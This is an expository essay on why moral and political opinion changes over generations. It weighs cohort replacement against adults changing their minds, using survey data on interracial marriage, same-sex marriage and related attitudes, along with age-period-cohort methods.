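# Why moral and political change takes generations, and what that means for long-term problems

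## What it means for a society to change its mind

A society changes its mind when a view that most of its members once held becomes a minority view, or when the majority comes to condemn a practice it used to accept. Slavery, the exclusion of women from voting and bans on interracial marriage all had wide support in countries where hardly anyone would defend them now. In each case, somebody had argued against the practice long before the majority agreed, often a lifetime before. Sociologists, psychologists, political scientists and historians disagree about how much of this delay comes from adults being slow to revise their views, and how much from the time it takes for one generation to replace another.

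### Knowing, approving, acting and legislating

A society "changing its mind" can refer to at least four separate events. People learn a fact, such as that lemon juice cures scurvy. They come to approve of a principle, such as that adults may marry whom they choose. They start to act on that principle. A court or parliament writes it into law. These events need not happen in that order, and decades can pass between them.

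Interracial marriage in the United States is a well-measured case in which law, approval and behaviour changed at different rates. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*, long before most of the public approved. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), 4 per cent of US adults approved of marriages between Black and white people in 1958, and only 20 per cent did a year after the ruling. Approval first reached a majority in 1997, thirty years after the law changed. Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* reports that the share of newlyweds who had married someone of a different race or ethnicity rose from 3 per cent in 1967 to 7 per cent in 1980 and 17 per cent in 2015. Pew counts marriages across all racial and ethnic lines, whereas Gallup asked only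 about those between Black and white people. There is no reason to expect the marriage rate to catch up with the approval rate, since most people who approve of such marriages will still marry someone of their own group.

Most Americans supported same-sex marriage before it became legal nationwide. Gallup first found majority support in 2011, and the Supreme Court's *Obergefell* ruling followed in 2015. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that support rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65 per cent in May 2026. While approval can drift by a point or two a year, a law stands until a court or a legislature removes it, which is one reason campaigners want laws.

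People can also act more tolerantly than their stated attitudes suggest. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere compared how American hotel and restaurant owners treated a young Chinese couple with what the owners said about serving Chinese guests. The owners' stated attitudes were far more hostile than their conduct in person (Tormala and Rucker, 2025, *Attitudes*). Later studies also found that attitudes sometimes predict behaviour badly. Some psychologists concluded that attitudes were not worth studying, but most tried to work out when attitudes guide behaviour.

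### Attitudes, norms, cohorts and adoption curves

An attitude is a person's lasting favourable or unfavourable view of something, which surveys try to measure. According to Tormala and Rucker, most psychologists think that people store attitudes in memory and retrieve them when needed, but some dispute that attitudes last and argue that people form them on the spot each time. If the second group is right about a given question, part of any change in the polls on it may come from wording or mood.

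A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they believe that others follow it and that others think they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which distinguishes these two beliefs. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also exist where nobody is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving Ik hunters went out alone to avoid sharing what they caught, because they all still recognised a rule of sharing.

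Because norms rest on beliefs about other people, they can outlive the attitudes that once went with them. In a 1972 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A landlord worried about what the others thought might still have turned the couple away, even though a survey of private views would have found no obstacle.

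INED, the French institute for demographic research, defines a cohort as a group of people who go through the same demographic event in the same year or period. Here the event is birth, so a cohort is the people born in the same year or span of years.

An adoption curve plots the share of a population that has taken up an idea or practice against time. The sociologist Everett Rogers made its S shape famous in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962): a few people adopt early, most follow quickly, and then the pace slows as fewer holdouts remain. Dearing's *Diffusion of innovations* applies the curve to beliefs and policies as well as products, and attributes the steep middle to informal opinion leaders who talk about the new thing and are seen using it. Real data don't always fit the S shape so neatly. In Gallup's polls, approval of interracial marriage rose in a nearly straight line, at about one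 and a half points a year from 1958 to 2013, and flattened only near the top, since a share can't exceed 100%. If there was a slow start, it came before Gallup began asking the question.

### The surveys

Most of what researchers know about slow change in attitudes comes from a few surveys that have asked new samples of people the same questions for decades. The best known is the General Social Survey. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it among US adults since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and every second year since, according to NORC's *About the GSS*. The World Values Survey runs at longer intervals but has covered far more countries, over 120 since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, with an eighth wave planned for 2024 to 2026. Gallup's trends go back further on some questions but have gaps, such as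 the lack of any reading on interracial marriage between 2013 and 2021.

The value of such a series depends on keeping its questions and methods the same. James Davis, who founded the General Social Survey, wrote in *An Almost Generation of Attitude Change As Captured in the GSS* (1997) that "it is hard to resist the itch to tinker". Some changes are now unavoidable. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) reports that the 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed web questionnaires with face-to-face interviews, and that fewer people agree to take part, so NORC has to weight the answers to match the census.

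Davis also used the survey to measure how fast American attitudes were changing. He followed some fifty questions from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, grouping the surveys into five blocks of years. Answers to nine of them hardly changed. Among the rest, the typical shift was about 3 percentage points from one block to the next and about 6 over the two decades. The largest was a 29-point rise among white respondents in support for open housing, meaning a ban on racial discrimination in the sale of homes. Davis called the overall rate of change "sluggish", though the averages are only a rough guide because he chose the questions himself rather than sampling them at random.

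### Age, period and cohort

The average answer to a survey question can change because of age, period or cohort effects, which Fosse and Winship (2019) define in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*. Age effects are changes over the course of a person's life. Period effects come from the events of particular years. Cohort effects arise as people born earlier die and people born later, with different characteristics, replace them.

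Self-rated health shows the effect of ageing. In Davis's data, the share of people rating their own health as good or excellent fell by about 6 points within cohorts over the two decades, as expected when people grow older. Happiness during the pandemic shows a period effect. The share of Americans calling themselves "very happy" in the General Social Survey fell from 31 per cent in 2018 to 19 per cent in 2021, much too fast for births and deaths to explain, though the change in interviewing methods during those years may account for some of the drop. Newspaper reading looks like a cohort effect. The share of Americans who did not read a paper every day rose by about 16 points over Davis's two decades, and he attributed about 13 of those points to younger non-readers replacing older readers.

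These examples are persuasive because everyone already has a good idea of what ageing and pandemics do. The survey figures alone would not settle the matter, because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus the person's age, so no analyst can hold two of these numbers fixed while the third varies.

In one hypothetical country, each later birth year adds one point of support for a policy, and neither ageing nor the passing of the years has any effect. Support rises only because people die and others replace them. In a second country, birth year makes no difference, but each calendar year raises everyone's support by one point and each year of ageing lowers it by one. A woman born in 1950 and interviewed in 1990, at 40, scores 1950 in the first country (her birth year) and 1990 − 40 = 1950 in the second. The scores match in this way for every person in every survey, so more interviews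 could not show which process was at work. The difference matters to a campaigner because, if current events stopped pushing support up, adults in the second country would begin to turn against the policy, while adults in the first would not.

Let α, π and γ be the yearly effects of age, period and cohort. Since age − period + cohort is always zero, adding any multiple ν of that sum to the model changes none of its predictions. The effects α + ν, π − ν and γ + ν therefore fit exactly as well as α, π and γ. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, shows, for example, that effects of 1, 1 and 1 are indistinguishable from 0, 2 and 0, or from 2, 0 and 2. He calls the whole set of equally good answers the line of solutions, and says that only a time machine or some technology for altering people's age would make it possible to tell them apart.

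Simpler designs have the same problem. A single survey that finds the old more conservative than the young cannot separate the effect of being old from the effect of having been born long ago. A study that follows one cohort through life cannot separate the effect of ageing from the effect of changing times. Fosse and Winship note two limits to the problem. It affects only the straight-line part of each effect, so a sudden jump or a bend in the trend still shows up. And an analyst who can defend an outside assumption, for instance that ageing does not make people more favourable to some policy, can often narrow the range of answers a good deal.

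Any estimate of how much change comes from cohort replacement depends on assumptions. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change in American views on interracial marriage to cohort replacement, using a statistical model that treats periods and cohorts as two sources of random variation. Fosse and Winship include this kind of model among those that pick one of the many solutions that fit the data equally well, often on assumptions with little theory behind them. Gallup's figures by age give some reason for doubt. In 2021, 91 per cent of Americans aged 50 and over approved. They had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64 per cent in any age group in Gallup's table. Leaving aside immigration and differences in who survived, a large share of them must have changed their minds as adults. The two results need not contradict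 each other outright, because Vaisey's figure rests on differently worded questions, and whether adults mostly keep the views they formed when young is a separate dispute.

A stable average can also hide opposing changes. Over the two decades Davis studied, the share of Americans who thought homosexuality "not always wrong" rose by less than one percentage point. The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones raised it by nearly 9 points, while changes within cohorts lowered it by nearly 8. Davis suspected that fear of AIDS caused the decline within cohorts, but noted that his method can't separate the effects of age from those of period or show why views changed.

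### Measuring the interval

Causes older than opinion polling have no such series, only dates. The table gives four well-known cases, each with two defensible starting points.

| Case | Early argument or proof | General adoption | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending British slavery | 1688 or 1787 | 1833 | 145 or 46 |
| Votes for women in Britain | 1792 or 1866 | 1928 | 136 or 62 |
| Same-sex marriage in the US | 1970 or 1989 | 2015 | 45 or 26 |
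| Citrus against scurvy in the Royal Navy | 1601 or 1747 | 1795 | 194 or 48 |

The earlier date in each row marks when someone made the case or stumbled on the evidence, more or less alone. Four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers in 1688. Mary Wollstonecraft remarked in 1792 that women ought to have political representatives. Two men applied for a marriage licence in Minnesota in 1970. A captain on an East India Company voyage gave his crew lemon juice in 1601. The later dates mark an organised campaign, a sustained argument or a proper test: the London committee against the slave trade, the women's suffrage petition that John Stuart Mill took to Parliament, Andrew Sullivan's magazine essay for gay marriage, and the naval surgeon James Lind's comparison of remedies.

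Choosing a different start date changes the interval by a factor of almost two for same-sex marriage and about four for citrus. The interval for slavery could be shorter still, since the committee of 1787 attacked the slave trade, and a national society against slavery itself dates only from 1823, ten years before Parliament acted. End dates are also debatable. British women over 30 who met a property test could vote from 1918, and most people enslaved in the British colonies were not fully free until 1838. Someone could make moral change look slow by starting with the Germantown protest, or quick by starting in 1823. The later start dates in the table seem fairer for judging how fast ideas spread, since a protest that hardly anyone read could not have persuaded the country. They give intervals of roughly 25 to 60 years.

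### The ideas that lost

All four rows end in success because an idea that never won has no date to put in the third column. Dearing notes that influential people more often ignore or reject an innovation, after which its curve stays flat or turns down. Historians know a great deal about the pamphlets against the slave trade and much less about pamphlets for causes that failed. A list of winners therefore cannot show what share of good ideas prevail. It also makes the wait look shorter than it is, because the average leaves out an argument first made in 1800 that still lacks a majority.

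The word "good" raises a different difficulty because the people applying it live after the event. From 1907 onwards, about thirty American states passed laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit, and many scientists and reformers supported these laws. An educated supporter in 1920 could have drawn a rising adoption curve for eugenics and deplored the ignorance that slowed it. Most people now agree with those the supporter would have called ignorant. Similarly, the people who call abolition good grew up in a world that abolition had shaped. That does not make them wrong, because anyone can examine the arguments against slavery on their merits. But the success of a view is weak evidence that it is right, since whichever view had won, its holders would probably have described the years before as a slow approach to the truth.

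## Generational replacement: how opinion shifts as people are born and die

Public opinion can change even if no adult changes their mind. Each year some people reach adulthood and others die, and if the new adults hold different views from those who died, the average shifts. This shift happens only as fast as people are born and die. It could explain much of the delay in accepting moral ideas, provided that adults keep the views they formed when young.

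### Why views might form early and then hold

The sociologist Karl Mannheim developed the idea in an essay of the late 1920s. He argued that people born in the same years share a position in history, much as factory workers share a position in the economy. That position makes some experiences available to them and rules out others, whether or not they notice. Mannheim asked his readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. In real societies, by contrast, new people keep arriving who meet the existing culture for the first time and use it differently from those who built it. Mannheim thought births and deaths shape a culture only through what people live through together, so he rejected the search by some of his contemporaries for a fixed biological rhythm of generations in history.

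Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (first published in 1965), called the turnover of a population through births and deaths "demographic metabolism". He argued that each year's newborns may threaten a society's stability but also give it a chance to transform itself.

Both ideas depend on the formative-years hypothesis, which is that early experience has a lasting effect on people's views. Van der Brug and Kritzinger (2025), in *Generations and political change*, put the formative years at roughly 15 to 25, after which people's views tend to become harder to change. In the best-known application of the hypothesis, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected people who grew up in the peace and prosperity after 1945 to care less about material security than their elders, who had known war and hardship, and to go on caring less as they aged. Americans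 who came of age in the 1930s, under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, were still unusually likely to identify as Democrats several decades later, according to research that Rekker reviews in *Electoral change through generational replacement*.

Cohorts also differ because they contain different kinds of people. Rekker notes that newer cohorts in Western countries are more educated, less religious and more ethnically diverse than older ones. Few people go back to university at 50, so these differences also last, and they can shift average opinion even if people's experiences at 18 had no special effect on their views.

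The age at which views settle probably varies with the subject. Van der Brug and Kritzinger suggest that children may form basic ideas about fairness, or prejudices against minorities, very early and largely from their parents, while party attachments form around the first vote. They also describe research on British and Swiss households that found that people who would end up in different social classes already differed politically in early adulthood, and grew further apart once they had settled into their jobs. The more closely children copy their parents, the less the generations differ, and the less opinion shifts when one replaces another.

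### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose each cohort makes up a share w of the adult population and a proportion p of it supports some idea. Overall support P is then the sum of w × p over all cohorts. Between any two dates, the change in P is

ΔP = Σ (Δw × average p) + Σ (average w × Δp)

where Δ means the change between the dates and each average is taken over the two dates. The first sum is the part due to replacement: some cohorts shrink or disappear while others grow or enter. The second is the part due to people within cohorts changing their answers, for whatever reason. The formula is an identity and holds for any numbers at all. Its one awkward spot is a cohort that has died out or not yet grown up by one of the dates, for which there is no p to measure. The usual solution is to assume that its p was the same at both dates.

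A hypothetical country has 60 adult birth cohorts of equal size, one for each year of birth, and everyone dies at the same age. Each year one cohort reaches adulthood and the oldest dies, so about 1.7 per cent of adults are replaced. At the start, 30 per cent of every cohort supports an idea. From then on, 70 per cent of each new cohort supports it, and nobody ever changes their mind. Support rises by (70 − 30) ÷ 60, or about 0.67 percentage points a year. It reaches 50 per cent after 30 years and 60 per cent after 45, then stops at 70 per cent after 60 years, when the last of the original adults has died. Van der Brug and Kritzinger repeat a comparison of replacement to a diesel engine, which starts slowly but runs for a very long time.

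In the example, replacement could move opinion by at most 1.7 points a year, even if every newcomer supported an idea and every person who died opposed it. American approval of interracial marriage rose almost that fast, by about 1.5 points a year for 55 years. For replacement alone to cause this rise, newcomers would have had to be about 90 points more favourable than those they replaced, throughout that time. The baby boom brought in young adults faster than the example allows, which lowers the required gap somewhat, but Gallup's figures by age rule out a gap near that size. Most attitudes change far more slowly. The attitudes Davis tracked typically shifted by about 6 points over two decades, which replacement alone could produce with a gap of only 18 points between those entering and those leaving.

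Persuasion can matter as much as replacement, even at a rate hardly anyone would notice among their own friends. If a net one adult in a hundred adopted the idea each year, the second sum in the formula would add nearly one percentage point, more than replacement contributes in the example.

Predicting opinion change from generational replacement assumes that the difference between young and old is a cohort effect and not an age effect. If 70 per cent of every cohort supports a policy at age 20, and that support always falls to 30 per cent as the cohort ages, average opinion stays the same as new cohorts replace old ones. A forecast based on what young people think today is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that they will still think it at 60.

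### Two models of the individual

Surveys that question new people each time cannot reveal whether any particular person has changed. A panel survey, which goes back to the same people, can. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used one to compare two models of how an adult arrives at an answer. If y is a person's answer at time t, active updating means

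yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + νₜ

and settled dispositions means

yₜ = U + νₜ

Here ν stands for anything that shifts the answer at that interview, such as a news story, a recent conversation or a misread question. Under active updating, the shift carries over into the starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, it wears off and the person returns to U, a baseline fixed before the study began. A settled person can still give erratic answers, since ν may be large every time for someone with no real opinion, but the answers scatter around the same point.

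Three interviews are the least that can tell the models apart. Suppose a woman rates a statement about working mothers at 2 on a five-point scale, and two years later at 4. Active updating predicts that she will say 4 the third time, since her latest answer contains everything relevant. Settled dispositions predicts 3, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good clues to her baseline. Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

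expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the predictive weight that falls on the second. If dispositions are settled, φ is 0.5, and lasting change moves it towards 1.

Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, over four years, between 2006 and 2014. For 75 items, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 did better than one that let it vary, so there was no sign of lasting change. These included many questions on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. By their count, lasting change involved less than 1 per cent of the sample on most items and more than 5 per cent on none. The items with the most change tended to be about things that had themselves changed, such as confidence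 in the executive branch after a new president took office, or in banks after a financial crisis. Gay rights were the main exception among moral questions, with all six items showing some lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is a survey question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If every change reflected a temporary departure from a person's usual view, half of those departures should have come at the first interview and half at the second, so about 129 people should have repeated their second answer at the third. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

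The surplus probably understates the number of converts, because some converts would also be among the 129 expected by chance. If every convert kept the new answer and half of the other switchers did, it would take about 37 converts to produce 147, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. The same correction would roughly double the paper's other percentages. They would still be small, but replacement over two years is also small, at 1.3 points in the example country. If all 37 converts had moved the same way, they would have shifted opinion slightly more than that. If they moved in both directions, they would largely have cancelled out, and φ cannot be used to tell which happened.

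The same data allow a test of the formative-years hypothesis. Of the 108 items with some sign of lasting change, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age. On most of those, younger adults changed more. General political views, trust in other people and views on special efforts to promote women at work showed no sign of lasting change after age 30, as the hypothesis predicts. On eight items, though, older people changed more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, a question that many people have no reason to consider until their own parents are old. The remaining 86 items showed no consistent pattern by age. The survey starts at age 18, so it would miss any view that had settled in childhood.

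*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeats the comparison with a different statistical method, which fits all three answers instead of predicting only the last. Its 536 data sets come from the same 183 items, nearly all counted once for each of the three groups, so the paper is more a check on the method than new evidence about opinion. The settled model did better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest too close to call. The updating model did better in all three groups on only three items: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring, because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, and a method that found no lasting change there would be suspect. But on 58 items the result differed between groups, so the result for any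 single item should be treated with some caution.

### What a four-year panel can miss

Survey error looks exactly like a passing change of mind, and it pulls φ towards 0.5 even when people are updating. A short calculation shows how strong the pull is. Suppose that everyone's true view takes a small, random, lasting step between interviews. Let s be the variance of those steps and e the variance of the error, both measured as multiples of the initial variance in people's true views. Then

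φ = (s + e + se) ÷ (s + 2e + se)

With no error, φ is 1. When s is 0.1 and e is 0.4, φ falls to about 0.57, within the range where most of the 183 items lay. A low φ could therefore come from a population in which everyone's opinions were slowly drifting.

Some evidence counts against that reading. Combining several questions into one scale cancels part of the error, and if e fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the formula would give a φ of about 0.68. When Kiley and Vaisey combined questions on subjects such as abortion, gender roles and trust, the answers did become more consistent, but φ did not rise. For those subjects at least, error doesn't seem to have hidden much drift.

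A change that moves everyone together is harder to rule out. Suppose some event permanently raises everybody's score by one point between the first interview and the second. People who scored above their neighbours before the event still do so afterwards, the constant α absorbs the extra point, and φ stays at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limitation, and it weakens one of their conclusions. American opinion on legalising marijuana shifted considerably in those years while φ for that question stayed low, so they infer that replacement caused most of the shift. But φ could have been just as low if adults in general had become more accepting of legalisation.

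In their 2021 paper, Vaisey and Kiley also fitted a very strict model, in which nobody updates and the average answer stays the same at every interview. It fitted 83 per cent of their cases acceptably, so large shared shifts were probably rare. But at the example country's pace, opinion would drift less than 3 points in four years, which a test like this might well miss.

Four years is also a short part of an adult life. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six longer-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. He replaced the two models with a third, in which each person starts at a different level and moves up or down in a straight line, with yearly fluctuations around it. He concluded that people do change lastingly over their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between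 people.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that Lersch's disagreement with Kiley and Vaisey is smaller than it looks. The sloping lines fit best for 297 of Lersch's 428 measures, and settled dispositions for 112. But the average person moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who kept moving in the same direction at that rate for fifty years would move about a third of a standard deviation. With enough people and enough years, a statistical test will find some change on almost any question, so counting the questions that show it reveals little about how much people change.

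Edelmann and colleagues therefore measured the amount of change by fitting Lersch's sloping lines to 609 items from seven surveys in the same five countries. They split the variation that the lines accounted for into stable differences between people and change within people over time. The share due to change, ω, had a median of 9.4 per cent and never exceeded 26 per cent. It was close to zero for many questions about civil liberties and abortion, and higher for life satisfaction and personal finances. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* also covers change that doesn't follow a straight line, and its conclusion, from 610 items, is the same.

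These figures are good evidence that most differences between adults already existed when the surveys began, but not that they date from youth. A man who changed his mind about divorce at 45 and joined a panel at 60 counts as stable. Adults can also contribute a lot to a shift in the average even when ω is small. If everyone's score rose gradually by three-tenths of a standard deviation over the course of a panel, an even split would become roughly 62 to 38. Yet the rise would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in answers, because people differ from one another so much more. Edelmann and colleagues are aware that small shifts can have large effects, but their suggestion that replacement probably drives much of the change in public opinion needs support from data on averages over decades.

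### Subjects that are hard to discuss

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) looked for such support in the World Values Survey, using 56 questions asked between 1981 and 2020 in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. For each question in each country, they fitted two models. One predicted answers from birth year alone, as if no cohort ever changed. The other also let each cohort's answers change linearly over time. Their measure, τ, is the variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second. A τ near 1 means that birth year alone accounts for nearly all the variation the second model explains, while a low τ means that cohorts changed over time.

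Most answers changed little in four decades. Views on whether homosexuality is ever justifiable changed most consistently across the countries. In the United States, τ for this question was about 0.67, so cohort differences accounted for the larger part of the change there, but adults also changed their views considerably. Confidence in institutions followed a different pattern. Argentinians of all ages changed their view of the courts around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship.

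To see whether the subject made a difference, the researchers asked about 800 people in the eight countries how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. In most countries, people rated suicide, euthanasia and abortion the hardest. Opinion on harder subjects had changed about as much overall as opinion on easier ones, but more of the change came through replacement. A question one standard deviation harder to discuss had a predicted τ about 0.15 higher. People may build their outlook on such views and so refuse to reconsider them. Or people who avoid a subject may never learn that others have begun to think differently, and so have no reason to reconsider their own views. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

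The method is biased toward birth year as an explanation. Later surveys contain more people born later, so the birth-year model can pick up some change that was really due to the passage of time. The bias may be modest. In an invented case where cohorts started out identical and all changed together, τ was 0.07 instead of 0. The online respondents who rated the subjects were also not a representative sample, and the eight countries do not include China, India or any Muslim-majority country. Still, the pattern is discouraging for reformers, since moral causes often concern subjects people would rather not talk about.

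### Longer lives and older electorates

When people live longer, a smaller share of the population is replaced each year. If the example country had 75 adult birth years instead of 60, annual turnover would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent. With the same 40-point gap between newcomers and the dying, opinion would then move by 0.53 points a year, and the 30-point rise would take 56 years instead of 45. The same arithmetic applies to any group whose members stay for life, such as a scientific field.

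Low birth rates slow the change further. If each new cohort in the original example were half the size of the one it replaced, opinion would shift by only about a third of a point in the first year, half the original pace. In many rich countries, people live longer and have smaller families, so the two effects combine.

Elections add another delay, because the formula must then weight each cohort by its share of voters rather than its share of adults. Young people vote less than older people, and a cohort that votes at half the usual rate has half the weight its numbers would otherwise give it. Rekker adds that young people with little education are especially likely not to vote, which was much less true of earlier cohorts. Young voters may therefore not represent the views of their whole cohort.

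An ageing population could also become more conservative simply because it has more old people. There is some evidence that ageing itself changes people. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reported on new research in which personal values shifted predictably over the life course. The effect on voting, however, seems small. Rekker pooled 258 election surveys of about 462,000 respondents in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2021, and found that people over 65 voted only slightly more conservatively after adjusting for generation and period. Differences between generations mattered more. The replacement of cohorts born before the Second World War accounted for much of the gradual decline of Christian democratic parties, and the newest generations were much less likely to vote for the main right-wing party in two-party systems. These results, like all attempts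 to separate age from cohort, depend on assumptions. Van der Brug and Kritzinger see good reason to doubt one in particular, that ageing affects every generation in the same way.

Longer lives slow only the change that comes from replacement. In Mannheim's imaginary society, where nobody is born or dies, the first sum in the formula would always be zero, and opinion could shift only if people changed their minds. Real populations are far from that point, but each added year of life expectancy makes the pace of moral change depend a little more on how willing adults are to reconsider their views.

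## When adults change their minds, and when they change back

Same-sex marriage is the best-documented moral question on which large numbers of American adults changed their minds. According to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025), support rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 42 per cent in 2004, 61 per cent in 2016 and a peak of 71 per cent in 2022. That is about 1.7 points a year. In the example country, generational replacement alone could produce that pace only if every newcomer supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died opposed it.

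The real gap between young and old was much smaller. In 2015, 71 per cent of adults under 30 and 41 per cent of those aged 65 and over supported same-sex marriage, according to *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), by the polling institute PRRI. With a 30-point gap, replacement adds about half a point a year. Religion Unplugged's *There’s A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians* cites figures in which support rose from 31 to 68 per cent in fourteen years, and includes a guess that at least 30 per cent of the country changed their minds. Replacement would explain about 7 of those 37 points, leaving 30, so the guess looks about right as a net figure.

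### Separating converts from newcomers

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the effect of people changing their minds from that of cohort replacement in three periods. They used the General Social Survey's question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, because the survey did not ask about marriage until the late 1980s. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018.

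Their method fits a straight-line relationship between people's answers, their birth year and the year of the survey. Multiplying the yearly effect of survey date by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying the effect of birth year by the shift in the population's average birth year gives the change due to replacement. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
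|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | 47.0 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

The totals in the last three rows follow from the percentages that Kranjac and Wagmiller report. (Their text gives the overall total as 37.0, apparently a misprint.) The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because opinion did not change in a straight line. The mismatch is worst in the first period, when the two parts nearly cancel out and leave most of the small rise unexplained.

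The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare. Replacement contributed about 0.3 points a year in the first period, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year to 0.9 and then 1.3. Replacement was therefore fairly steady, and the sharp acceleration came from adults changing their minds.

The method does not solve the age-period-cohort problem. It counts any effect of ageing on individuals as change within cohorts, and it may count some of the differences between age groups as cohort replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe the cohorts of the 1970s and 1980s as becoming less accepting as they aged, but fear of AIDS, the cause Davis suspected, would produce the same figures. The later rise in acceptance is less ambiguous, because ageing would hardly have made people less accepting before 1991 and then much more accepting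 afterwards, so something in the later years must have changed their views.

When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, race, region, family structure and political views, the replacement effect fell by 46 per cent for the whole period, while the change within cohorts barely moved. A good part of the replacement effect thus came from differences in the makeup of the newer cohorts, who were, for instance, better educated and less religious. Such differences explain little of why adults within a cohort changed their minds.

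These results can be consistent with those in Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, where birth year alone captured about two-thirds of the explained variation in American views on homosexuality. Kranjac and Wagmiller divided up only the rise in average approval, whereas variation between people includes the disagreement between old and young that exists even in a year when nothing changes. Birth year can therefore be the better guide to who approves of homosexuality while changes of mind account for most of the increase in approval.

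### Old people changed too

In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (2007), Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler tested the belief that people over 60 rarely change their views. They used 25 rounds of the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004, with 46,510 respondents according to Newswise's *aging makes us more liberal not more conservative*. The questions covered historically subordinate groups such as women and Black Americans, the civil liberties of people outside the mainstream, and private matters such as the right to die. Views within cohorts aged 60 and over often changed more than views among people aged 18 to 39, and mostly became more tolerant.

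Both age groups did, however, become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008). Older people also started out much more conservative, so they had further to move, and they remained the less liberal group. The study does not show that ageing itself makes people more liberal, contrary to the press release's title. Some of the apparent change among older people may have occurred because educated people tend to live longer and to be more tolerant.

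PRRI's polls on same-sex marriage support the same conclusion. In 2015, 48 per cent of people aged 50 to 64 and 41 per cent of those aged 65 and over were in favour. By 2025, support among people aged 65 and over had risen to 61 per cent. Everyone in the 2025 group had been at least 55 in 2015, so unless supporters were much more likely than opponents to survive the decade, at least one in eight people in the group must have come to support same-sex marriage after the age of 55.

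This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the settled-dispositions model, but gay rights were already the main exception in Kiley and Vaisey's panel. Adults probably keep most of their moral views most of the time, and the change in their views on gay rights was unusual.

### What could have moved so many people

Personal contact is the usual explanation. As more gay men and lesbians came out, more Americans learned they had a gay friend, relative or colleague, and people who do tend to be more accepting. The correlation somewhat overstates the effect of contact, because people come out more readily to those they expect to react kindly. Still, contact explains the breadth of the change better than most other explanations do, because gay children are born to conservative parents as well as liberal ones. Contact across racial lines is less widespread, since a white family can go for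 generations without a Black relative.

Television and public argument may have had a similar effect without personal contact. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention the comedian Ellen DeGeneres, who came out in 1997, and the gay characters in popular series of the time. They also describe a shift in the debate from religion and morality to civil rights, which allowed believers to separate what their church taught from what the law should permit. In experiments, appeals of this kind have made people more accepting of same-sex marriage. Contact, television portrayals and the civil-rights argument all became more common together, so this evidence doesn't establish how much each contributed.

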